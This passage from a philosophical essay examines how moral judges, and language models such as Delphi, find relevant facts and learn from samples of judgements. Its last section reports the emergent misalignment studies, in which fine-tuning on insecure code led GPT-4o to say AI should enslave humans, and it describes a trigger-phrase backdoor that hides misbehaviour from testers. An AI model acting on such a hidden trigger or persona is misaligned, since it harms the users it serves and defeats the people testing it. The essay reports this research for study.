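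We can use the three institutions to estimate how confident such a person would have to be. Suppose the government introduces one institution now, another in ten years and the last in twenty, and we add up the scores over fifty years. Leaving things alone gives 50 × 5 = 250. Completing the reforms gives 10 × 4 + 10 × 3 + 30 × 9 = 340. But if a new government refuses to add the third institution, the country is left with two, and the total is 10 × 4 + 40 × 3 = 160. Starting the reforms has an expected total above 250 only if the chance of finishing them is above 50 per cent, so a reformer who is sure that 9 is the right score for all three may still be unwise to begin.

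Gaus's argument weakens Simmons's reply without refuting it. A climber may well need to know where the summit is and still have no map, and a bad map could send her down into a valley for nothing. Karl Popper had earlier made a related complaint about grand plans for society. People are likely to revise their aim along the way, and the steps they have already taken may then lead away from the new aim.

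The third premise is less secure than the others. Interactions can make nearby societies surprising too. In the first set of scores, a country with titles and courts is one reform away from the best arrangement, but one couldn't tell this from its score of 3. Distance also depends on where one starts. A public health scheme may be a large departure for one country and ordinary in the country next door, so people can sometimes learn about a distant arrangement by asking those who live under it. They can't do this for most philosophers' ideals, which nobody has ever tried. Gaus himself hopes that an open society, in which groups with different ideas of justice try different things and learn from one another, will explore more of the landscape than any one group could.

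### When to trust a local comparison

A person can judge whether one arrangement is more just than another without knowing the ideal, as long as she compares everything the change affects. Deciding whether to make the change is harder, and the risk of error depends on how the reform interacts with other institutions. Free school meals will help hungry children whether or not their country has good courts or an honest land registry, but written land titles may do nothing for a farmer, or may harm him, if no court will enforce them. A reformer can therefore trust a local comparison more readily for the meals than for the titles.

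A reformer can avoid ever accepting a loss if, from each arrangement short of the best, at least one available reform is an improvement, even if some reforms don't help in every setting. For example, if titles help only after courts exist, but courts help from the start, she can begin with the courts. To see this, she must know something about how titles and courts work together, but that is general knowledge about institutions and much less than a description of a perfect society. Where she suspects that several reforms work only as a set, she can try the whole set in one province. If the reformer with the eight arrangements had tried the reforms separately, however carefully, the results would have been a reason to give up.

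She should also ask whether the reform will make a better one harder to achieve later. A scheme that expires after five years unless parliament renews it is easier to correct than one that creates a powerful industry. The campaigner for public health insurance has a reasonable worry about the employers' scheme if she can identify the companies and voters likely to block her plan. But the objection that a perfect society would not insure people through their employers does not, by itself, give the uninsured a good reason to wait.

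How bad the present injustice is also matters, because its victims keep suffering while reform is delayed. Defenders of slavery claimed that a higher civilisation depended on it. They were asking enslaved people to bear a certain and terrible wrong for a distant benefit that nobody had good reason to expect.

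## Telling which facts matter and which can be ignored

A reformer who compares two provinces cannot look at every difference between them, so she has to pick out the ones that matter. Similarly, the woman who promised to help her friend move must think of anything that might cancel her promise without going through everything that conceivably could. The relevance problem is how a reasoner with limited time finds the facts that matter without checking every fact. Many philosophers call it the frame problem, a name from early research on artificial intelligence.

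### Robots, bombs and refrigerators

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised a narrow version of the problem in 1969. As *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) explains, they wanted programs to deal efficiently with the facts that an action does not change. Suppose a program keeps track of 1,000 facts about a house and can perform 100 actions. Painting the door does not change the number of stairs, but a program that reasons by strict logic cannot infer this without a statement to that effect. Its programmers would need nearly 100,000 such statements to cover every fact that each action leaves unchanged. Logicians later found ways to avoid this, such as a default rule that every fact stays the same unless another rule changes it.

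The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the difficulty went beyond logic. In his story, a robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of an action before performing it. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and started on another proof. Their next robot separates relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is listing thousands of things to ignore.

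Jerry Fodor gave the problem its most general form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), where he argued that evidence for a belief may come from anywhere among our other beliefs. Nobody can rule out in advance that a fact about plants will matter to astronomy. In a later essay, he added that assuming most things stay the same does not help unless we know which things to count. His example was to call every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so that switching on the fridge changes a fact about every particle.

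Fodor's claim resembles the premise that any fact could be a defeater, and it is true in the same limited sense. A fact about plants could matter to astronomy, but it usually doesn't. How people find the few facts that do matter is still a puzzle, but that is not evidence that they check all the others. If they did, they would be as slow as Dennett's robots, and the borrower would still be checking irrelevant facts when his friend came back for the sword.

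### Mastery without exceptionless rules

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons draw a lesson for ethics in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). Cognitive scientists have often described thinking as the transformation of mental representations by rules that one could write into a computer program. Horgan and Timmons think that the frame problem has lessons for this picture of the mind, and that these lessons extend to moral judgement. Roughly, the argument is:

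1. Someone who has mastered morality can usually tell which facts matter in a new situation.
2. The frame problem suggests that people do not do this by applying exceptionless rules to what they know.
3. So people can master morality without such rules.
4. So people could master morality even if no set of exceptionless principles captured all of it.

Horgan and Timmons also think the frame problem supports a stronger view, that no set of exceptionless principles captures all of morality. This needs further argument. A fielder can catch a ball without knowing the equations that describe its flight, and morality might similarly conform to principles that nobody uses. Horgan and Timmons say only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for the stronger view, and that cautious claim seems about right.

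The weaker conclusion matters more for what a judge has to know. If it is correct, she does not need a theory that would give a verdict on any fully described case, though she may still need looser principles. The woman with the boxes thinks about threats and fraud, not the wallpaper, because she knows in general what tends to cancel promises.

The first premise is true only up to a point, since people who would normally help a stranger may fail to notice him when a lawnmower is running. Language models make the second premise harder to assess. A language model runs on exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but its programmers did not write rules about which facts matter morally. If such a model can pick out the relevant facts, then Horgan and Timmons were right that doing so does not require exceptionless rules about moral relevance. But a machine would then be able to manage relevance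 while following exact rules of another kind, so the frame problem would not show that minds work differently from computers.

### Checking every combination

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, uses a salad bar to explain why speed alone does not let a computer avoid the relevance problem by checking everything. A customer who considers 30 ingredients separately has 30 decisions to make. But ingredients that are delicious separately, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple, may be disgusting together. To be sure of the best salad, the customer has to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients make 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, of them. At one salad a second, this would take him about 34 years. A machine that considered a billion salads a second would need only about a second for 30 ingredients, but 37 years for 60 and 39 billion years for 90.

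Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The salad problem is not tractable in this sense, because each new ingredient doubles the work. Someone organising flood relief with 30 possible measures to choose from faces much the same problem. For example, sending ambulances to a hospital may be pointless if another measure closes the only road to it.

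Stenseke examines problems that arise for consequentialism, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics, and finds that most of them are intractable, especially if the agent has to solve them perfectly. The sources of difficulty include the number of possible plans, working out what causes what, anticipating how other people will respond, and learning from examples. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that any agent has to accept solutions that are good enough for the time available.

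This is a problem for the view that a judge must survey everything. The customer in the example can tell immediately how any given salad would taste, but he has too many salads to consider. If sound judgement required a complete survey, nobody would have judged soundly about anything complicated, and a careful relief organiser would fail the requirement just as a careless one would. Stenseke suggests that if human moral thinking must also be tractable, this limits the problems we can reasonably expect followers of a moral theory to solve.

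However, these results are mostly about finding the best option, and many judgements require much less. A customer who spots a death cap among the mushrooms can reject the more than 500 million salads that contain it without imagining how any would taste. Comparing two particular relief plans may also be quite easy. And the customer can choose a decent salad quickly if he knows something general about which flavours go together.

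### Cases padded with detail

Moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Researchers have seldom tested it in language models under realistic conditions. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of these models and found only one in which a model had to extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information instead of a prepared case.

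In a prepared case, the writer has already picked out many of the facts that matter. They leave out irrelevant details, choose verbs like "steal" and "save", and finish with a question that makes the dilemma explicit. Readers also expect every detail in a short story to be there for a reason. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested how models do without this help.

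In the first experiment, the researchers used 12 cases from earlier research, including that of Heinz, who cannot afford the overpriced drug that might save his dying wife. Six models and a group of lay people listed the morally relevant features of each case, weighted them, gave reasons, recommended an action and suggested what else it would be useful to know. Then 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. Although the researchers had selected the best lay answer to each case for the comparison, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks.

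For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new cases, removing morally loaded language and adding irrelevant details. In one, Ethan visits a home on a warm day to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. Boxes and bags cover the floors, and a train goes by. The three children are thin, their clothes are threadbare, and they try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat. He also describes what he saw to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The case does not mention neglect, so the reader has to notice the possibility.

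This time 586 assessors took part. The table shows the chance, calculated from the researchers' estimates, that an assessor would prefer a model's list of features to the lay list. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Standard cases | Padded cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
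| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Three of the six models did worse than lay people at picking out features in the padded cases, and two of them, Claude and Gemini, were also worse at weighting those features. None was significantly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did not do significantly better than lay people on any measure.

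The differences are modest, and the assessors were members of the public, so the results show whose answers looked better to ordinary people. In the published version, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) report that nearly three-quarters of assessors, on average, agreed about which of two answers was better, and acknowledge that style may have influenced them. Nobody tested the 12 new cases without the padding, so the models may have done worse because of the irrelevant details, because the relevant facts were less obvious, or because they had seen the older cases in training.

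### The same features with and without noise

Several of the same researchers later introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases, in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). Eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case. They did this again after the researchers added noise in the form of a short emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. The researchers used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a long string of numbers to measure how similar the two lists were. A score of 1 would mean the lists matched completely.

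The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, while a model's lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69 on average, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but it does not seem to have changed their content much. A much smaller model did worse, with some scores near or below the level for unrelated cases, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

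The two studies can both be right, because the second used newer models and a different test. In the padded cases, models had to find facts that no loaded word pointed to, such as the state of the children's clothes. MORPH-1K favoured cases whose wording had the clearest moral content, so the relevant facts may have stood out even in the noisy versions. The earlier study also compared models with people, whereas MORPH-1K compared each model with itself. A model could be worse than people at finding the relevant features and still find the same ones every time.

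A model can therefore be stable and still be wrong. Kilov and colleagues note that a model could pass their own test perfectly by producing the same generic list for every version of a case. A high average can also hide one serious omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean case, and nine of them have a close match in the noisy version, with a similarity of 0.9. The nearest match for the tenth, which decides the case, scores only 0.6, but the average is still 0.87.

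A stable list of features does not guarantee a stable verdict either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), the source of the emotional stories in MORPH-1K, used them to test verdicts. It placed a story about something like a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before a choice such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. With unpleasant stories, one small Llama model became about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the clearly better action. Three of the four models in the main tests were small, so the effect may differ in size in the models in MORPH-1K. But a model might recognise that the victim's injuries matter and the smell does not, and still give a different answer because of the smell.

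Noticing relevant facts is also different from leaving out irrelevant ones. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reexamined a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written lists of what a good analysis should cover. When three leading models answered the dilemmas freely, they scored between 68 and 72 per cent against these lists. When asked to write such lists themselves, the same models captured between 84 and 89 per cent of what the philosophers had included. Even a very small model captured 81 per cent. This suggests that models can identify more of what matters than their ordinary answers include. But a list that mentioned everything would capture 100 per cent, so the result does not show how well the models can tell what to leave out.

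### Whether any detail is safely irrelevant

Researchers who add "irrelevant" details to a case assume that they can recognise such details. Someone who accepts holism about reasons may object that no detail can be ruled out in advance, because its relevance depends on the rest of the case. The padded cases give this objection some support. The warm weather on the day of Ethan's visit looks like padding, but threadbare clothes would be more worrying in the snow. In another case, Sakura must decide what should happen to her sister Hinata, who is on a breathing machine, is unlikely to recover and has left no instructions. The detail that both sisters enjoyed windsurfing may also be padding, but someone trying to work out what Hinata would have wanted could reasonably take it as a small clue to the kind of life she valued.

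Weather or hobbies can matter in some cases, but a researcher only has to judge whether a detail matters in the case at hand, after reading all of it. For MORPH-1K, two experts checked 30 of the modified cases and agreed almost completely that the additions did not matter. Some of these additions would matter morally in other circumstances, so the researchers were not assuming that a feature's relevance is fixed. A holist could still imagine further facts that would make one of the additions relevant, but those facts are not in the case. As with the leaves on the neighbour's tree, a judge has no reason to worry about them without some sign of them.

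A harder problem is that a fact can be irrelevant to whether an act was right but still relevant to what we should believe about the act. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were given the same text again. Changing how the story was told, for example by putting it in the third person, altered 24.3 per cent.

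Some of the altered verdicts may be reasonable, even though what happened between the people is the same in both versions, but it would be surprising if nearly a quarter of them were. A man who describes his own quarrel has a motive to leave things out, so a sensible reader may trust him less than a neutral narrator. The researchers suggest that models treat the narrator's perspective as a clue to the social context. The format of the test also had a large effect, and it is hard to see how format could be evidence about a quarrel. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed whether a model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, or where the instructions appeared, the verdicts agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

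### Responding to what does matter

A good judge also has to change her verdict when a relevant fact changes. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities called for testing both abilities. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026) illustrates the proposal in an interview with the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie is part of planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A model that condemned every lie would pass any test that changed only the day, but fail one that included a surprise party.

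Haas and colleagues also recommend testing models on new and unusual cases, because their training data probably includes the standard ones and expert commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the danger a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Varying the facts helps expose this, since someone who has memorised the right answer to one case may not know which changes would make it wrong. Hills's test of whether Eleanor can reason from chicken to eggs works the same way.

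Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how 22 models respond to facts known to influence people. They began with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing the leader of a gang to save its hostages. In different versions, they spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims members of the agent's family. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

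The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Making the victims family members had the largest effect on people's answers, about 12 percentage points, and spelling out the benefit had the smallest, about 8. For most models, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not always shift as people did when the context changed. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, similarly found that slight changes to the wording of 30 other moral scenarios made models' ratings less like people's, by an amount that varied between models.

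These results show that models respond to context, but not that they respond to it correctly. A judge who had already taken a benefit into account would have no reason to change her mind when it is spelled out. Philosophers disagree about whether a person may break a rule for his own family that he should keep for strangers, and the answers of 132 people do not settle this, since they may be showing favouritism. Sauter and Schirmer can make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity. This could be useful, but more sensitivity is an improvement only where the context ought to matter.

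Researchers can look inside a model for the considerations its answers rest on, but they should not assume that a part active during moral questions is tracking what matters in the case. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 14 fairly small models on 227 pairs of phrases. The phrases in each pair differed in a moral standard, in another standard such as etiquette or prudence, or in a descriptive quality. The components that changed a model's moral answers were about as important for the other kinds of evaluation. A separate set of internal features, which could have been mistaken for detectors of moral content, responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

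### Noticing that something is missing

A judge may respond well to every fact she has and still go wrong because she lacks an important one. Only three of the 69 papers in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether models can tell when they need more information. Four of the six models in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment were better than lay people at suggesting useful further information, as was Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second. But the researchers had asked for suggestions, and noticing that something is missing is harder without a prompt. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models choosing which patient should receive a kidney expressed indecision much less often than people did, even though they could opt to toss a coin.

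*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of facts as sufficient if knowing them would settle the answer, whatever they turned out to be. Suppose we know that an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle, and we want to know which. It is sufficient to learn whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If we ask about gills first and the answer is yes, the animal is a shark and we can stop. If it is a penguin, we may need all three answers.

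The borrower is in a similar position. If he learns that his friend is raving, he can keep the sword without asking anything else. If his friend is calm, he may need to find out whether the calm will last. How much he has to learn depends on what he finds, but he doesn't need to know everything about his friend in either case. In the terms of the dependence claim, he needs to know a part, *L*, for which the verdict is the same in every whole he still has reason to take seriously.

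Huang and colleagues tested models on 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge, none of them specifically about ethics. The models usually recognised that they lacked information but underestimated how much. In logic problems where two facts were missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They also tended to stop asking before they had enough information. The models solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied the missing facts, so poor reasoning does not explain these failures, at least in those problems.

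Most of these problems came with a fixed list of possible questions, which people making a moral decision rarely have. *AM-Bench* (2026) looks at AI agents that carry out tasks from incomplete instructions. When the goal was unclear, giving the agents the information they asked for would have raised their success rate by an estimated 15 percentage points. But it would have done little to stop them from violating constraints on how to do the task. This may be because agents rarely ask about restrictions they have no reason to suspect.

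Ethan at least has some reason for suspicion. He does not know whether the children are hungry or naturally thin, whether the boxes are there because the family is moving, or whether a social worker already visits. He probably can't find out by himself. But he can see that somebody should find these things out, and he can report what he saw to a child protection service, whatever his boss says.

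## What AI models learn from examples of moral judgement

Ethan's suspicion draws on things he learned long before he entered the house, such as what neglected children look like and why a boss might want something kept quiet. A language model that reads about his visit also draws on earlier learning, but its learning came from text, including moral judgements people made about particular cases. Researchers can test experimentally whether such a sample of judgements can prepare a model for other cases, which is one version of the dispute about local knowledge.

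### What a sample can support

Suppose engineers collect 10,000 short descriptions of things people do and pay annotators to label each one "wrong" or "acceptable". They then adjust the numbers inside a model until its labels mostly match the annotators'. The model reasons from local data in the sense that it learned from a finite set of cases that people chose and judged.

A large model can memorise the labels it was trained on, so matching them is little evidence that it can judge new cases. Engineers therefore test it on cases kept out of training. If they draw the test cases at random from the same source as the training cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the model's error rate on the test is likely to be from its error rate on the whole source. The chance that the two rates differ by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2*nε*²), where *n* is the number of test cases. With 1,000 test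 cases, the chance of a difference of more than 5 percentage points is at most about 1.3 per cent.

This formula does not include the number of cases in the source, so 1,000 cases are as informative about a billion others as about a million. The engineers also do not need a theory of why the labels are right. This supports the view that limited knowledge is often enough for moral judgement, though "error" here only means disagreeing with the annotators.

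The guarantee no longer holds when the cases a model is given differ from those it was trained on, a change called distribution shift. Suppose 95 per cent of the descriptions concern private life, where the model matches the annotators 98 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent concern medicine, where it matches them 40 per cent of the time. Its overall score is 95.1 per cent, but if a hospital uses it only for medical questions, its score will be 40 per cent.

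If the sample had contained no medical cases, the test would have shown nothing about them. Two models could agree on every case in the sample and disagree on every medical one, much as two of Dretske's meters could agree on every reading below 100. To extend their confidence to medicine, the engineers would need a further assumption, such as that lying and consent matter there in much the same way as in private life. A holist about reasons may doubt this, and if moral factors interact freely, no practical sample will include most of their combinations. But someone could have good evidence that the two kinds of case are alike in this way without grasping the whole of morality.

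Before large language models are trained on labelled moral judgements, they learn to predict an enormous amount of text, including novels, court reports, sermons and philosophers' arguments about moral judgement. Their knowledge is still partial, because the text is finite and favours what people bother to write down, but it isn't confined to the experience of one community.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put a model called Delphi online. Visitors could type in any action and get a moral verdict on it. The accompanying paper, *Delphi* (2021), pointed out that broad ethical rules are easy to state but hard to apply. For example, helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not.

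The developers of the AI model Delphi trained it on examples of moral judgement. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, which came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid tasks online. The developers preferred examples to principles because they thought AI systems struggled to apply abstract rules when the rules conflict, and because they wanted to rely as little as possible on their own values. They traced the method to Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements about cases.

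Delphi agreed with the annotators on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen, against 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, a much more capable general model. Delphi's developers had trained it to reproduce labels of this kind, and GPT-4's had not. This gave Delphi an advantage, so its higher score does not show that it had better moral judgement.

With only a thousandth of the training examples, Delphi still reached 86.9 per cent accuracy. Fewer than 2,000 judgements are hardly enough to teach anyone what is wrong with most of the things people do, so the model must have relied heavily on its earlier training on general text and common-sense questions. Jiang and colleagues also compared training on simple actions, such as speaking, with training on a mixture that included actions in context, such as speaking loudly in a library. The mixture gave higher accuracy, 89.7 against 87.1 per cent, although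 it contained only a seventh as many examples. One would expect this if factors interact, since nobody can learn how loudness and libraries combine from cases in which they never occur together.

Delphi's verdicts also changed with relevant context, though nobody had given it a list of exceptions. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. In 259 new situations that added context to a simple action, its verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and by a similar amount in about three-quarters of cases. A defender of local knowledge can fairly cite this as evidence that judgements about cases alone can teach a reasoner something general about which facts change a verdict.

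### Cyborgs, potatoes and billionaires

Visitors soon found much stranger verdicts. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, becoming a robot was "bad" but becoming a cyborg was "acceptable". In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Colin Allen and Brett Karlan report verdicts that spending $15 on one's children's Christmas presents was reasonable, $15 million was okay and $15 billion was wasteful. The first version also condemned violently mashing potatoes to feed one's children. The annotators had presumably objected to violence against people and animals, and few are likely to have considered mashing potatoes.

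Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, examined a later version of Delphi more systematically. It disagreed both that following a society's traditions can never be wrong and that doing so may be wrong, although one of these must be true. It rejected every questionnaire item about harming some people for a greater good and condemned sacrificing one person for others in eight stories, but in another story it approved of pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar from five workers to one. It also classed 11 of 16 merely odd actions as wrong, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad.

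These errors have different sources. The contradiction about tradition suggests that Delphi responded to wording as well as meaning, like the models whose verdicts changed when researchers altered how a story was told. The ketchup judgement came partly from the data, because the developers deliberately included judgements about manners along with judgements about morals. In the streetcar case, many people would, like Delphi, pull the switch but refuse to push a man off a bridge. They may have no consistent principle for a model to learn.

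In another test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, and about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2 per cent. The change may not be pure inconsistency, since the original wording can be read as a claim about the world as it is, and in some places poor people do not have the right to own property. But a user who wanted a moral judgement would not know that adding "should" could change the answer.

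### Whose judgements, and about which cases

Delphi's best-known critics, Talat, Blix and colleagues, argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that people who average moral judgements misunderstand what they are averaging. When many visitors to a fair guess the weight of an ox, the average is close to the truth because the ox has a weight and the guessers' mistakes tend to cancel out. Moral mistakes often do not cancel out. For example, prejudice against Roma people is widespread in parts of Europe, and a model that learned from everyone there would learn the prejudice too.

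Averaging can also produce a set of judgements that no sensible person holds. Suppose three annotators consider whether a patient has a right to his test results, whether a nurse must tell him the results if he has that right, and whether the nurse must in fact tell him.

| Annotator | He has the right | If he has the right, she must tell him | She must tell him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
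| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. A model that learned every majority label perfectly could therefore still have inconsistent views, and more data of the same kind would not help. Someone would have to compare the three judgements to find the contradiction. This gives holism modest support, although the "whole" in this case is only three judgements.

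In the published version of *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) add an objection about sampling. Delphi's training cases would have to be representative of all the situations that call for a moral judgement, and nobody knows what would make a sample representative. It may not even be possible to determine in advance which parts of the context a decision will require. At best, they say, the model will mimic the people who labelled the cases, as they were at the time.

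Hoeffding's inequality does not help here because it requires a definite source from which to draw cases, and there is no list of all moral situations. But if this is a reason to distrust every judgement learned from a sample, it applies to people too, since nobody's upbringing is a random sample of moral situations. Unlike Delphi, people have ways to notice that a case is unusual. They can ask questions, hear complaints and change their minds. Talat and colleagues similarly argue that societies came to reject slavery because people disputed the accepted view, whereas a person whom Delphi judges has nobody to dispute with.

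Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that a model that learns only from what people approve of will give ethical answers only if it is lucky enough to receive ethical inputs. Olson thinks an agent should grasp some basic moral norms without relying on evidence of what people approve of. Reflective equilibrium has faced the same complaint, since it cannot guarantee a good result to someone who starts from bad judgements. A few firm norms would reduce the luck involved, but someone has to choose them, and a bad choice would also cause harm.

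### The reply and the later versions

The institute soon added disclaimers to the website. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, it also changed how it reviewed programs before public release, and the team accepted that Delphi's answers leaned towards the views of ordinary American workers. Fraser and colleagues found that the answers resembled the views of a narrower group, namely young, liberal and highly educated Westerners.

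By 2025 Delphi's developers, Jiang and colleagues, had conceded much of the criticism. They describe Delphi as an experiment that is not ready to guide anyone's decisions, and they release the training judgements without endorsing them. They also note that Rawls himself later thought ethics must work from principles as well as cases, and they built two new versions of Delphi with this in mind.

Delphi+ was also trained on about 78,000 questions that the public had typed into the Delphi website, with answers corrected by paid workers. Many of the questions concerned race, gender and other social identities. This training reduced the share of statements about human rights that the model rejected from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. It addressed distribution shift by adding the kinds of case that users raise and the first sample had neglected, which required some idea of where the gaps were but no new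 theory.

The other version, DelphiHYBRID, breaks an action into parts. For "mass genocide for greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on paraphrases of it, and on pieces such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good". It adds verdicts from ten moral rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed, such as "do not kill". It then marks which verdicts conflict and calculates which to discard so that the rest fit together as well as possible. It did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on provocative questions from the website, but 2 per cent worse on ordinary ones.

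Jiang and colleagues write that such cases require "a holistic assessment of constituents, top-down principles and their interactions". The assessment is holistic only in a narrow sense, since it covers just one sentence, its paraphrases and ten rules. It resembles the paediatrician's attempt to reconcile her beliefs about Ruth more than a survey of everything that matters.

Developers now mostly try to give good values to general assistants, rather than build separate models to judge short descriptions of conduct. These assistants have to act as well as judge. People or other models compare an assistant's possible answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Many companies also write a document that describes how the assistant should behave. The comparisons are still a finite sample, so it remains uncertain how the assistant will handle cases they don't cover.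 This matters more when the assistant can send emails and run programs.

### Insecure code

An experiment from early 2025 showed that a small sample can have far-reaching effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without saying so. The examples contained no opinions about people, politics or AI.

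The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what a bored person might try. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were what the researchers called misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. On a larger set of questions fixed beforehand, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the eight questions. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50 per cent for some models.

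A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. A second control kept the flawed code but had the user request it for a class on computer security. This educational version did not have the effect either, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also notes in its summary of the study. The assistant wrote the same insecure code in both sets, but it betrayed a trusting user in the original set and did what a teacher had asked in the educational one.

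So the model learned from more than the code itself. Something about the context of the request, probably the deception it implied, determined what the model carried over to other subjects. Anyone who thinks an act can be understood only as part of a larger situation can claim support from this, although the larger situation here was only a sentence or two about why the user wanted the code.

In two other variations, the models misbehaved mainly under particular conditions. In one, the assistant in the training examples wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would probably have missed the problem. In the other, the researchers trained models to continue lists of numbers with ones that have sinister associations,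 such as 666. These models misbehaved mainly when a question was formatted like the training examples. Both are small examples of distribution shift, and a good test score is weak evidence of good conduct if the test cases lack the feature that triggers the misbehaviour.

### Why the effect spreads

Researchers have several explanations, which may be compatible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after similar training. They used a method that separates this activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one sort of text. One feature that became more active after the training responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this feature in the original model, its answers became misaligned, and when they weakened it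 in the altered model, its answers improved. On this account, the model's original training text included many villains, and the later training on insecure code made the model more likely to answer as one of them would.

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it to be safe and helpful. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as narrow fine-tuning undoing some of that training. This could expose a persona, so the two accounts do not obviously conflict. They would differ about a model that had never had safety training, because there would be none to undo.

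In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the effect spreads beyond the subject of the training examples. They trained models on bad medical advice and tried to make them bad at nothing else. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for any change in the models' answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the models drifted back towards being bad in general. Fitting the training examples also took a smaller change to the models if they became bad in general than if they became bad only at medical advice.

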